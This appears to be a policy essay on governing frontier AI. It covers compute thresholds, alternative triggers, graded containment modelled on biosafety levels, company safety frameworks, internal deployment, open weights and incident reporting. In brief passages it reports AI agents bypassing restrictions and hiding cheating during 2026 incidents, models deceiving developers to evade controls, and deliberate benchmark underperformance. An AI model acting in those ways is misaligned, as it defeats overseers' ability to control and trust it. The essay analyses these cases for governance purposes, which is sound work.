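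For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's threshold but a little over a third of California's. A model of this size would reach the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and California's after about 42 trillion.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, training it would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

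A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance, so it can do this calculation before training. Outsiders can estimate the total from the hardware. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 52 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The formula covers only the main training run, or pretraining. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report industry estimates that later training took 10 to 20% of total compute in mid-2025, and many observers expected that share to grow. Near a threshold, the share can determine whether the law covers a model. A model with 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining uses about 9.4 × 10^25 in total if later training is 10% of the total, so California's law does not cover it. If later training is 20%, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26 and the law applies.

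### Where compute misleads

No research shows that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The Biden administration chose the higher figure for a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had been trained with that much compute. Maldonado writes that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. He cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

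Maldonado takes this as a sign of over-inclusion, meaning that the law covers models that don't pose the risk it addresses. Their developers then pay for audits and reports that protect nobody, and officials with little technical help have more paperwork to read. Ball and Ramakrishnan share this worry. But a growing number of covered models doesn't by itself show that the threshold is too low. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help somebody make a weapon today, it will still be able to in 2030, when 200 others can as well. The threshold becomes too low if society's defences improve, or if the aim was only to watch the few most advanced models. California's legislators did have that aim, so the criticism has force against their law.

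Under-inclusion, or missing models that do pose the risk, is harder to see because nobody files reports on models the law doesn't cover. One cause is that reaching a given capability takes less computing over time. If that amount halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 6 × 10^24 four years later, and a developer could reproduce it without crossing even the EU's threshold.

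Distillation is quicker still. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and get much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The state laws count the computing used to train a model and to modify an earlier one, but they don't clearly include the computing used to train a separate "teacher" model. The first version of New York's law would have addressed this, but the amendment removed that provision.

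Companies that adapt somebody else's open-weight model also seem to fall outside the California and New York laws, because both count a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the qualifying amount of computing. This is sensible for the many businesses that fine-tune a model to answer customers' questions, but it also leaves out anyone who fine-tunes one to remove its safeguards.

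The third problem is computing at the time of use. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a threshold of 10^26 training operations that the governor vetoed that month. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model, which cannot be determined by counting training operations.

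Counting the computing used to train a model also requires judgment. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing it used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that crashed. If a model keeps learning after release, its training may never end. Two states with identical statutes could settle these questions differently, and a developer near the threshold has an incentive to prefer the answer that leaves it uncovered. These difficulties matter mostly for models close to a threshold, since a model at five times the limit is covered however its developer counts a crashed run.

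### Testing capabilities directly

If compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, lawmakers could base the rules on capability tests instead. The AI Act already allows for more than compute, which only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure these capabilities in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Officials would combine a model's scores on several general benchmarks into one number and compare it with a threshold based on a reference model. A group of experts would oversee the choice of benchmarks, and the method would need updating every six months. The study also considers how to stop companies from deliberately underperforming on the benchmarks.

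This would handle distillation and cheap training well, since it doesn't matter how the model got its score. But a general score is still a proxy, because a model can be excellent at mathematics and useless to someone growing a virus. Maldonado instead wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, to define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to the risks in question.

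Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two sound objections to capability triggers. First, dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, so a developer might not learn that the law applied until the risky part had begun. Second, if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look. A compute threshold avoids this second problem, because a covered developer stays covered whatever it finds in testing.

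Capability tests therefore work better for deciding how strictly to treat a covered model than for deciding whether to cover it. The EU's rebuttal procedure uses them in roughly this way, though the developer still benefits from a low score.

### Counting a model's users

A model can also do widespread harm without being especially capable. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose counting the people who use a model. Their main concern is bias. A chatbot that slants its answers on a political question may barely change any one person's opinion, but the effect could add up across millions of users. They think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that the milder harms are almost certainly happening already.

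They measure reach by the number of people who interact with a model directly, for example by typing prompts or uploading documents. Companies that offer a model to many users would report each month how many people sent it more than a set number of requests, counting internet addresses for unregistered users. They would also count customers who connect their own software to the model, and if that software had many users of its own, the company running it would report those too. The regulator would add up the figures for each model, which matters for open-weight models that several companies host. Some people would be counted twice, but the authors expect the effect to be negligible. They reject surveys, partly because users often don't know which model they are using, and download counts, because a download is weak evidence of use.

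A threshold based on user numbers would probably be in the millions. The AI Act gives some legal support for using one. When the Commission considers designating a model, it must consider the number of registered end-users, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. But the Act also defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the developer of a popular model with unremarkable capabilities could argue that user numbers alone don't justify designation.

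User counts are hard to dispute, and companies mostly collect them already. But Röttger and colleagues exclude people who are merely affected by a model's decisions, because otherwise almost everybody online would count. If a thousand lenders shared one model, the count would include a few thousand loan officers and none of the applicants. It would also have missed the incidents of 2026, which happened in testing. The number of users is a reasonable threshold for duties about bias and misinformation but a poor one for containment, because it is late to start containing a model once it has millions of users.

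### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the threshold to the company rather than the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

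They compare AI with banking and medicines. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, and what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make that pill more dangerous. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail, so American regulators set many of a bank's duties by its size and character. AI developers are more like banks in this respect, because they keep changing their products and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

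Some dangers are not tied to any one model. A rival government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer might also combine a powerful agent with a weaker model that has dangerous biological knowledge. Rules for the whole company can address these cases, and they cover a large developer's distilled and reasoning models without anyone having to count operations.

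Spending is also known early, since companies set budgets in advance, and it changes more slowly than the technology. Companies could still game a spending test, because the sample text counts spending only if the work aims at something like human-level general ability, and their lawyers could dispute that at length. The test also doesn't cover a small company with a dangerous model that was cheap to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that gap to spare startups and focus scarce officials on the biggest developers.

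The revenue test in the state laws is a cruder version of the same idea. It uses last year's sales, so a new laboratory with billions from investors but no product yet escapes the strictest duties. Spending would be the better measure because it shows what a company can build. Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest a mixture, in which a model triggers the law but the duties cover the company's wider activities. The state laws already do this in part, since their duties cover security and the developer's internal use of its models.

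### Compute as a first filter

The table shows how the choice of measure changes which of four hypothetical developers the rules cover. It assumes that the user threshold is 10 million and that the models perform as well as they can on the capability test.

| Developer | EU presumption | States' strictest duties | Capability test | User count | $1 billion R&D test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory: 5 × 10^26 FLOP, $10 billion revenue, $8 billion R&D, 300 million users | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
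| New laboratory about to release its first model: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $1.5 billion R&D | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Small firm with a distilled model close to the best: 5 × 10^24 FLOP, $40 million R&D, 20,000 users | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Popular but ageing chatbot: 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, $2 billion revenue, $300 million R&D, 60 million users | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

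The measures give the same result for the leading laboratory but different results for other developers. The capability test does best in the table, but only because the table leaves out the test's main problems, which are late results and models that underperform on it.

The argument for a compute threshold is that it works well enough for deciding which developers deserve a closer look. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three criteria. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has devised a better trigger based on a property of the model.

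A first filter, like any screening test, should err towards covering too many models, provided that a later step releases the harmless ones easily. That favours the EU's design, which sets a low threshold and gives developers a chance to rebut. But if proving that a model is unremarkable takes months and a team of lawyers, the low threshold places a heavy burden on developers who should be exempt. The American states have chosen a high threshold with no rebuttal, which keeps most developers out of the system but leaves nobody with the power to bring in a dangerous model that falls below it.

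The small firm with the distilled model is the hardest case for any filter based on size. The EU could designate its model as posing systemic risk, if officials learned of it in time. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but it left the problem to future legislation.

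## Levels of containment for more capable models

A developer covered by the law may have one model that can do little harm and another that can break into well-defended computer networks. Any single set of safeguards would be too heavy for the first or too light for the second. Graded containment matches the safeguards to each model's capabilities. The developer defines a dangerous capability in advance and tests whether a model has it. If it does, the developer must put the corresponding safeguards in place before the next step, such as releasing the model or training it further. Anthropic published the first such scheme in September 2023 and modelled it loosely on the safety levels of biological laboratories.

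### The four biosafety levels

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describe four biosafety levels in their manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. Each level after the first adds precautions to those of the level below.

| Level | Typical agent | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Basic good practice, such as washing hands and not eating at the bench |
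| 2 | *Salmonella* | Staff trained on the agent, restricted entry, and enclosed cabinets for work that could splash or create airborne droplets |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Cabinets for all open work with the agent, two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows inwards and does not recirculate |
| 4 | Ebola virus | An isolated zone or separate building, sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, and a shower on the way out |

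Health authorities sort biological agents into risk groups according to how sick they make people, how easily they spread and whether a treatment exists. In the United States, the lead scientist and the institution's biosafety committee usually then choose the biosafety level for the planned work, with federal recommendations as a guide. British laboratories have less discretion, because an official list assigns each agent to a hazard group and regulations set the minimum containment for each group. The level also depends on the work, so staff can handle blood samples containing HIV at level 2 but need level 3 to grow the virus in industrial quantities. In 2020 the World Health Organization moved its biosafety manual away from fixed levels and towards a risk assessment for each procedure.

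Nobody knows how often laboratory containment fails. Many countries don't make laboratories report accidents. In a 2024 review in *The Lancet Microbe*, Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found, in reports published from 2000 to 2021, 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of a pathogen. These are minimum figures, and they don't give a failure rate because there is no count of the hours that people work safely.

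Some of the best-known failures happened because somebody wrongly cleared dangerous material for a lower level of containment, not because a high-level laboratory was breached. In 2004 two researchers in Beijing caught SARS in an ordinary laboratory from virus that colleagues wrongly believed they had inactivated. The outbreak infected nine people and killed one. In 2014 a high-containment laboratory at the CDC sent anthrax to less protected laboratories after a procedure failed to kill all of it, though nobody fell ill. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it clears a dangerous model for a lower level because its tests missed the danger.

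### From capability to safeguard

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers with published safety frameworks. It finds that the frameworks share a basic structure built on capability thresholds.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives a novice (anyone with basic relevant training) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Before each major release, OpenAI runs automated tests, having set in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can order slower and more expensive studies, such as laboratory trials. If the group concludes that the model has reached the threshold, staff must show which safeguards address each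 route to severe harm and how well they work. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

Test results soon go out of date because models improve between assessments and users find ways to get more out of them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore sets "alert thresholds" below the real ones, to warn that a model might reach a real threshold before its next assessment. Choosing the size of that margin is guesswork. Anthropic once specified a sixfold buffer but dropped it in 2024 because the science could not support a precise number. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Biologists rarely have this problem with a known pathogen because its effects on people are already documented.

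### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has used the second version of its framework since April 2025 and confirmed in May 2026 that it remained the foundation of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three capabilities: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A High rating requires stronger security and, for the first two capabilities, safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical rating, for an unprecedented danger, also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified those safeguards.

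The 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework removed the "low" and "medium" risk ratings. It also stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear risks to a category for further research. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above medium risk. That rule concerned the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller in practice than it sounds. Dropping persuasion was a bigger change, because no threshold in the framework now covers it.

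The Critical level had its first test in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model in development, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and reported that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It also judged the new safeguards sufficient and released Astra that month, initially limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

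This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does at some commercial cost, but weaker evidence that the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI wrote the stricter controls, applied them and approved the result in under four weeks, and outsiders had no earlier Critical standard to compare the controls with. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model. Other layers of protection back up the refusals, but the framework sets no pass mark for judging whether 91.5% is enough.

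### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. Its levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and accelerated or automated AI research. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company must have a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

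Each level has a recommended degree of security for the model's weights, on a one-to-five scale from the research organisation RAND. The levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation call for slightly more than security level two. A model that has substantially accelerated AI progress calls for security level three, and one that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost calls for security level four. Google DeepMind says these recommendations are meant to be proportionate. For example, a stolen hacking model would be dangerous, but defenders could automate too, so the company thinks the harm to innovation from tighter security would probably outweigh the benefit.

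Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the framework's definitions in September 2025 and explained how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The current version, 3.1, followed in April 2026 and added "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. One level covers a model that is so stealthy and aware of its situation that, without further safeguards, Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the update an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph, which supports that criticism.

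### Anthropic's move away from fixed levels

Anthropic made the largest change. Its first policy defined "AI Safety Levels" with required safeguards for each, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if the safeguards for the next level were not ready. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer makes that promise unconditionally.

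Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has been in force since 8 July. It sets four thresholds:

- a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage;
- a model can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind;
- AI systems have enough access and independence that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
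- AI automates research, or dramatically accelerates it, in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

For each threshold, the policy separately lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the first threshold, the company keeps its existing protections, such as filters on dangerous requests and special access for vetted users. The industry recommendations get much stricter at the higher thresholds, where protections should make even well-funded attackers unlikely to steal or misuse a model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting those recommendations on its own.

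The company gives two reasons. Listing controls for future models proved "overly rigid", so it now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, much as the World Health Organization now asks laboratories for a risk assessment. It also argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions. An Anthropic insider replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, that earlier versions had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. Both are right, and a reader deciding how far to rely on a voluntary commitment should give equal weight to the company's right to revise it.

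The research threshold shows how hard it is to write such definitions. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. If the effective computing power behind the best models normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant. So AI could be doing a large share of the work without meeting this part of the threshold.

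Anthropic also has no threshold for cyberattacks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that hacking nonetheless accounts for more of the changes in the company's latest risk assessment than anything else. A model like Astra would therefore reach a formal level for cyberattacks at OpenAI and perhaps at Google, but not at Anthropic.

Written safeguards also have to work in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. For those eleven months, the company had formally adopted the right level of containment, but part of its traffic lacked a central protection.

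| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) | 3.4 (July 2026) |
| Main triggers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, stealth | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |
| Before release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm | Acceptable remaining risk, with a safety case at critical levels | Company's planned safeguards and published risk analysis |
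| If rivals do less | May lower safeguards but must stay above the rival's | May count rivals' weaker safeguards when judging misuse and security | Not bound to the industry-wide standard |

### Relaxing safeguards when rivals do less

OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also find that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic, by contrast, will delay its own development as necessary to meet a high standard if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model able to automate AI research, or that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Otherwise, it promises to consider a pause. If it relies heavily on the argument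 that others are just as dangerous, its board and an independent trust must approve.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses when the danger is misuse. A criminal refused by one model can turn to another that is equally capable, so the first company's strictness may do little except inconvenience honest customers. The safeguard is then no longer suitable under the proportionality test. But requiring a company to remain more protective than its rival does not stop standards from falling. If one company blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor blocks 50%, the first could drop to 60% and still be more protective. If the competitor then dropped to 20%, the first could drop to 30%. Only the condition about overall risk prevents this, and the company itself decides whether it has met that condition.

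The case is much weaker when the danger comes from the model acting against its developers' intentions. If a laboratory abroad handled Ebola on an open bench, that would not justify another laboratory doing the same, since each adds its own chance of an outbreak. Each badly controlled AI agent likewise adds to the total risk. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this. It includes the weakness of other companies' safeguards as a factor in assessing misuse, but not in assessing whether a model that automates research or might evade oversight is safe to deploy. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, applies to all three of its tracked capabilities.

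### The EU Code of Practice

The companies wrote these frameworks for themselves and can change them. In the EU, the companies must also comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, offers providers of models with systemic risk a way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

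A signatory writes a safety framework and sends it to the Commission's AI Office. For each systemic risk, it normally defines a series of tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it expects one of its models to pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far. The estimate gives officials some warning and makes it harder for the company to reach a dangerous capability unprepared.

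Before placing a model on the EU market, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It also runs lighter tests at set points during the model's life, for example after a certain amount of training or when more people get access. The amount of detail should be proportionate to the risk, and small companies can qualify for simpler procedures.

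The chapter gives no figure for acceptable risk, so the provider writes and justifies its own criteria, with a safety margin for what it doesn't know. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if the model meets those criteria. Two companies could therefore put the same capability in different tiers, as the three frameworks above already do. Biosafety avoids most of this inconsistency because an outside authority classifies the pathogen. No authority yet knows enough about AI to publish an equivalent list, and the companies that know the most would also benefit most from lenient classifications.

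The Code still makes it harder for companies to retreat from their safety commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic now address legal requirements in documents separate from their voluntary policies, so dropping a promise from a voluntary policy does not release a company from its obligations in Europe. The Code also refers throughout to risks stemming from the provider's own model. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards because a rival had none would have to argue that a risk no longer stemmed from its own model once other models posed it too, and the AI Office could reject that argument.

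### Models used only inside the company

The most capable models usually run first inside the company that built them, where employees use them to write code, conduct research and train newer models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes these internal deployments as among the least governed uses of AI, because most regulation starts to apply when a product goes on sale. The AI Act imposes some duties before that point, but it largely doesn't cover tools that a company never intends to market. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's emergency services office.

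Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that it had trained a stronger model for internal research and did not plan to release it. Anthropic's own policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides that such a model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. It may keep using the model during that time.

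The other two frameworks also treat internal use more lightly. OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of any system rated High for cyberattacks, and its Critical level applies throughout development. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only for external release. It also reviews "high-risk" internal uses of models that reach its research or stealth levels, but does not require this review for further development.

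Lighter rules for internal use make sense where the risk is misuse, because a few hundred vetted employees are less likely to build a weapon than millions of strangers. Researchers also need to run a model to find out what it can do. Neither argument applies to theft or to a model that exceeds its instructions, and an agent on a company's own network has access to code, computing power and future models that no customer would get. The incidents of 2026 all began in internal training or testing. Since then, OpenAI has extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including during training, and Anthropic has widened its monitoring to most of its staff's use of frontier agents.

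Biosafety has no comparable gap, because its rules apply from the moment a sample arrives, whether or not anyone plans to sell a product made from it. The closest equivalent for AI would be to require containment during training whenever a developer's forecasts suggest that the model could cross a threshold, and to lower the containment level if tests show that it has not. This would slow some harmless research, but only at companies training models near the frontier.

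### Releasing a model's weights

Many of the safeguards in these frameworks, such as monitoring, account closures and vetted access, work only while the developer runs the model. Once the weights are published, the developer loses these safeguards and users can remove the rest. A developer considering open release therefore has to assess what the model could do after a determined user modifies it, including with better techniques developed in later years. OpenAI's framework partly does this by treating releasing the weights as a change that can require a new assessment and by calling for tests on modified versions of the model. Google DeepMind's framework allows weaker security than it recommends if the company decides that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks, but it gives no method for comparing them.

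Open releases by other developers also limit what any one company can achieve by containment. In December 2026, the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones in overall performance by about three months. If the same lag held for dangerous abilities, an ability that a company restricted in September could appear in a downloadable model by late December. Three months is a rough guide, because the gap in a field such as virology may differ from the gap on general benchmarks.

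The value of a three-month delay depends on how people use it. In cybersecurity it can help a great deal, because defenders with early access to a model can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. OpenAI plans to give defenders this kind of early access to Astra's advanced abilities. The same delay would leave people almost as exposed to biological weapons as before, because developing and stockpiling a vaccine and improving ventilation in public buildings take years.

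This makes open release easier to justify for most models than for those with serious biological capabilities. For models in between, a developer could wait to publish the weights until similar closed models had been in wide use for some months. That would give people time to discover misuse and strengthen defences, and researchers and small businesses would still get the model eventually. But the delay would work only if the leading open-weight developers, several of them Chinese, also waited. A country that imposed it alone would mostly hold back its own developers.

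### How far the biosafety analogy holds

An AI model's danger varies far more with circumstances than a pathogen's does. Ebola virus is equally deadly whether the person handling it is developing a vaccine or planning an attack. Changing the scale or method of work can change the containment level a laboratory needs, as with HIV, but the pathogen itself stays much the same. A model that only answers questions becomes more dangerous when someone connects it to the internet, lets it run for days or makes a thousand copies. The danger also depends on who is using the model, since the same request about a software flaw may come from a hospital's security team or from a gang trying to extort the hospital.

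Mehta proposes a score that takes some of this into account:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A hypothetical model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would score 10^24 in a closed test, with autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.01. If the company released the same model to the public as an agent, with autonomy of 0.9 and reach of 0.8, it would score 1.44 × 10^26, or 144 times as much. A level based on this score would rise when the company gave the model new tools or more users, even if its weights had not changed.

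The formula uses training compute as a proxy for capability, so it shares that measure's weaknesses. It also depends on knowing a model's actual reach. In the Anthropic incidents, staff wrongly believed the tests were cut off from real systems, so they would have entered a reach close to zero. Mehta suggests a minimum value for reach so that no powerful model counts as harmless just because someone has isolated it. With a minimum of 0.1, the score in the closed test would be ten times higher.

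The analogy is therefore a better guide to how a system of levels should work than to what the levels should be. Biosafety suggests that containment should begin before the dangerous work does, that safeguards should accumulate as the hazard increases, and that people should take the most care when deciding whether material is safe enough for a lower level. Biologists can usually have another laboratory confirm what a sample is, but an AI company that puts its own model in a lower tier is mostly asking others to trust its tests. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the evidence there did not adequately support the company's conclusion.

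## Checking what developers say about safety

A developer knows much more about its model than anyone outside the company, and it loses money if the safety tests go badly. Outsiders can check its safety claims in ways that range from reading what it publishes to stationing their own people in its offices. More intrusive checks usually reveal more and cost more, so under the proportionality test a regulator has to consider whether a less intrusive one would work as well.

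| Check | What it can reveal | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | What the company promises, and whether it later changes the promise | Staff time, some commercial secrets |
| Incident reporting | Failures that the company noticed and recognised as serious | Embarrassment and lawsuits |
| Whistleblower protection | Problems that managers know about and have not disclosed | Little, apart from answering mistaken reports |
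| Requests for documents | Internal test results and decisions, if officials know what to ask for | Lawyers' and engineers' time |
| Outside audit | Whether the company's controls work as it claims | Fees, and access for outsiders |
| Government testing | What the model can do, judged with secret knowledge of real threats | Possible delay to a release |
| Evaluators inside the company | How staff make decisions, and problems nobody has written up | Constant exposure of secrets |

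The order is only rough, since a badly drafted request for documents can take up more of a company's time than a short audit.

### Publication and "trust but verify"

California's SB 53 relies mainly on the lighter checks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them because they have much of the technical expertise. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims. The disclosures should also help legislators write better laws later.

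The California Legislature requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use national and international standards and industry best practices. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain why. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements about catastrophic risk.

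Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures, and a company only has to explain whether and how it manages the risks. This gives company lawyers a reason to write vaguely. Almost any test would satisfy a promise to "test for biological risks before release". But if the company names the tests and the score that would delay a release, the attorney general can find out whether it kept its word.

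Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California's early choices include how detailed frameworks should be and which companies to cover. Precise promises go out of date quickly, which is partly why Anthropic dropped its fixed list of future safeguards. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a standard that would still apply as the technology changes. A company's answer should name the person who made the decision, give a date, include a number that others can measure, and state whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop the system. A company that calls a model safe should also describe what would show that the model is unsafe.

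So far California has trusted developers' safety claims more than it has verified them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) credits the law for the volume of disclosure but finds that it provides no dedicated regulator and imposes no duty to keep validating a model's reliability.

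### Incident reports

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. CSIS notes that the EU's code of practice also sets deadlines by severity, the shortest being two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

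Most categories in California's definition of an incident require injury, death or catastrophic harm, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused none of these. It seems to qualify only under the remaining category, which covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did bypass restrictions and try to hide their cheating, but lawyers could dispute whether this showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

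The reporting deadline also starts at discovery. OpenAI took about two months to understand the unauthorised traffic on its network, and even a scrupulous company might have reported nothing in that time. Large developers send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use. These are due every three months or, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

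Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to get enough information about serious incidents and to decide how officials will pick out the important reports. These aims conflict in a small office, because a low reporting threshold will leave staff spending their time on trivial faults, while a high one will exclude near misses that warn of something worse. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a set of proposals released on 18 November, would expand reporting but needs new legislation to take full effect.

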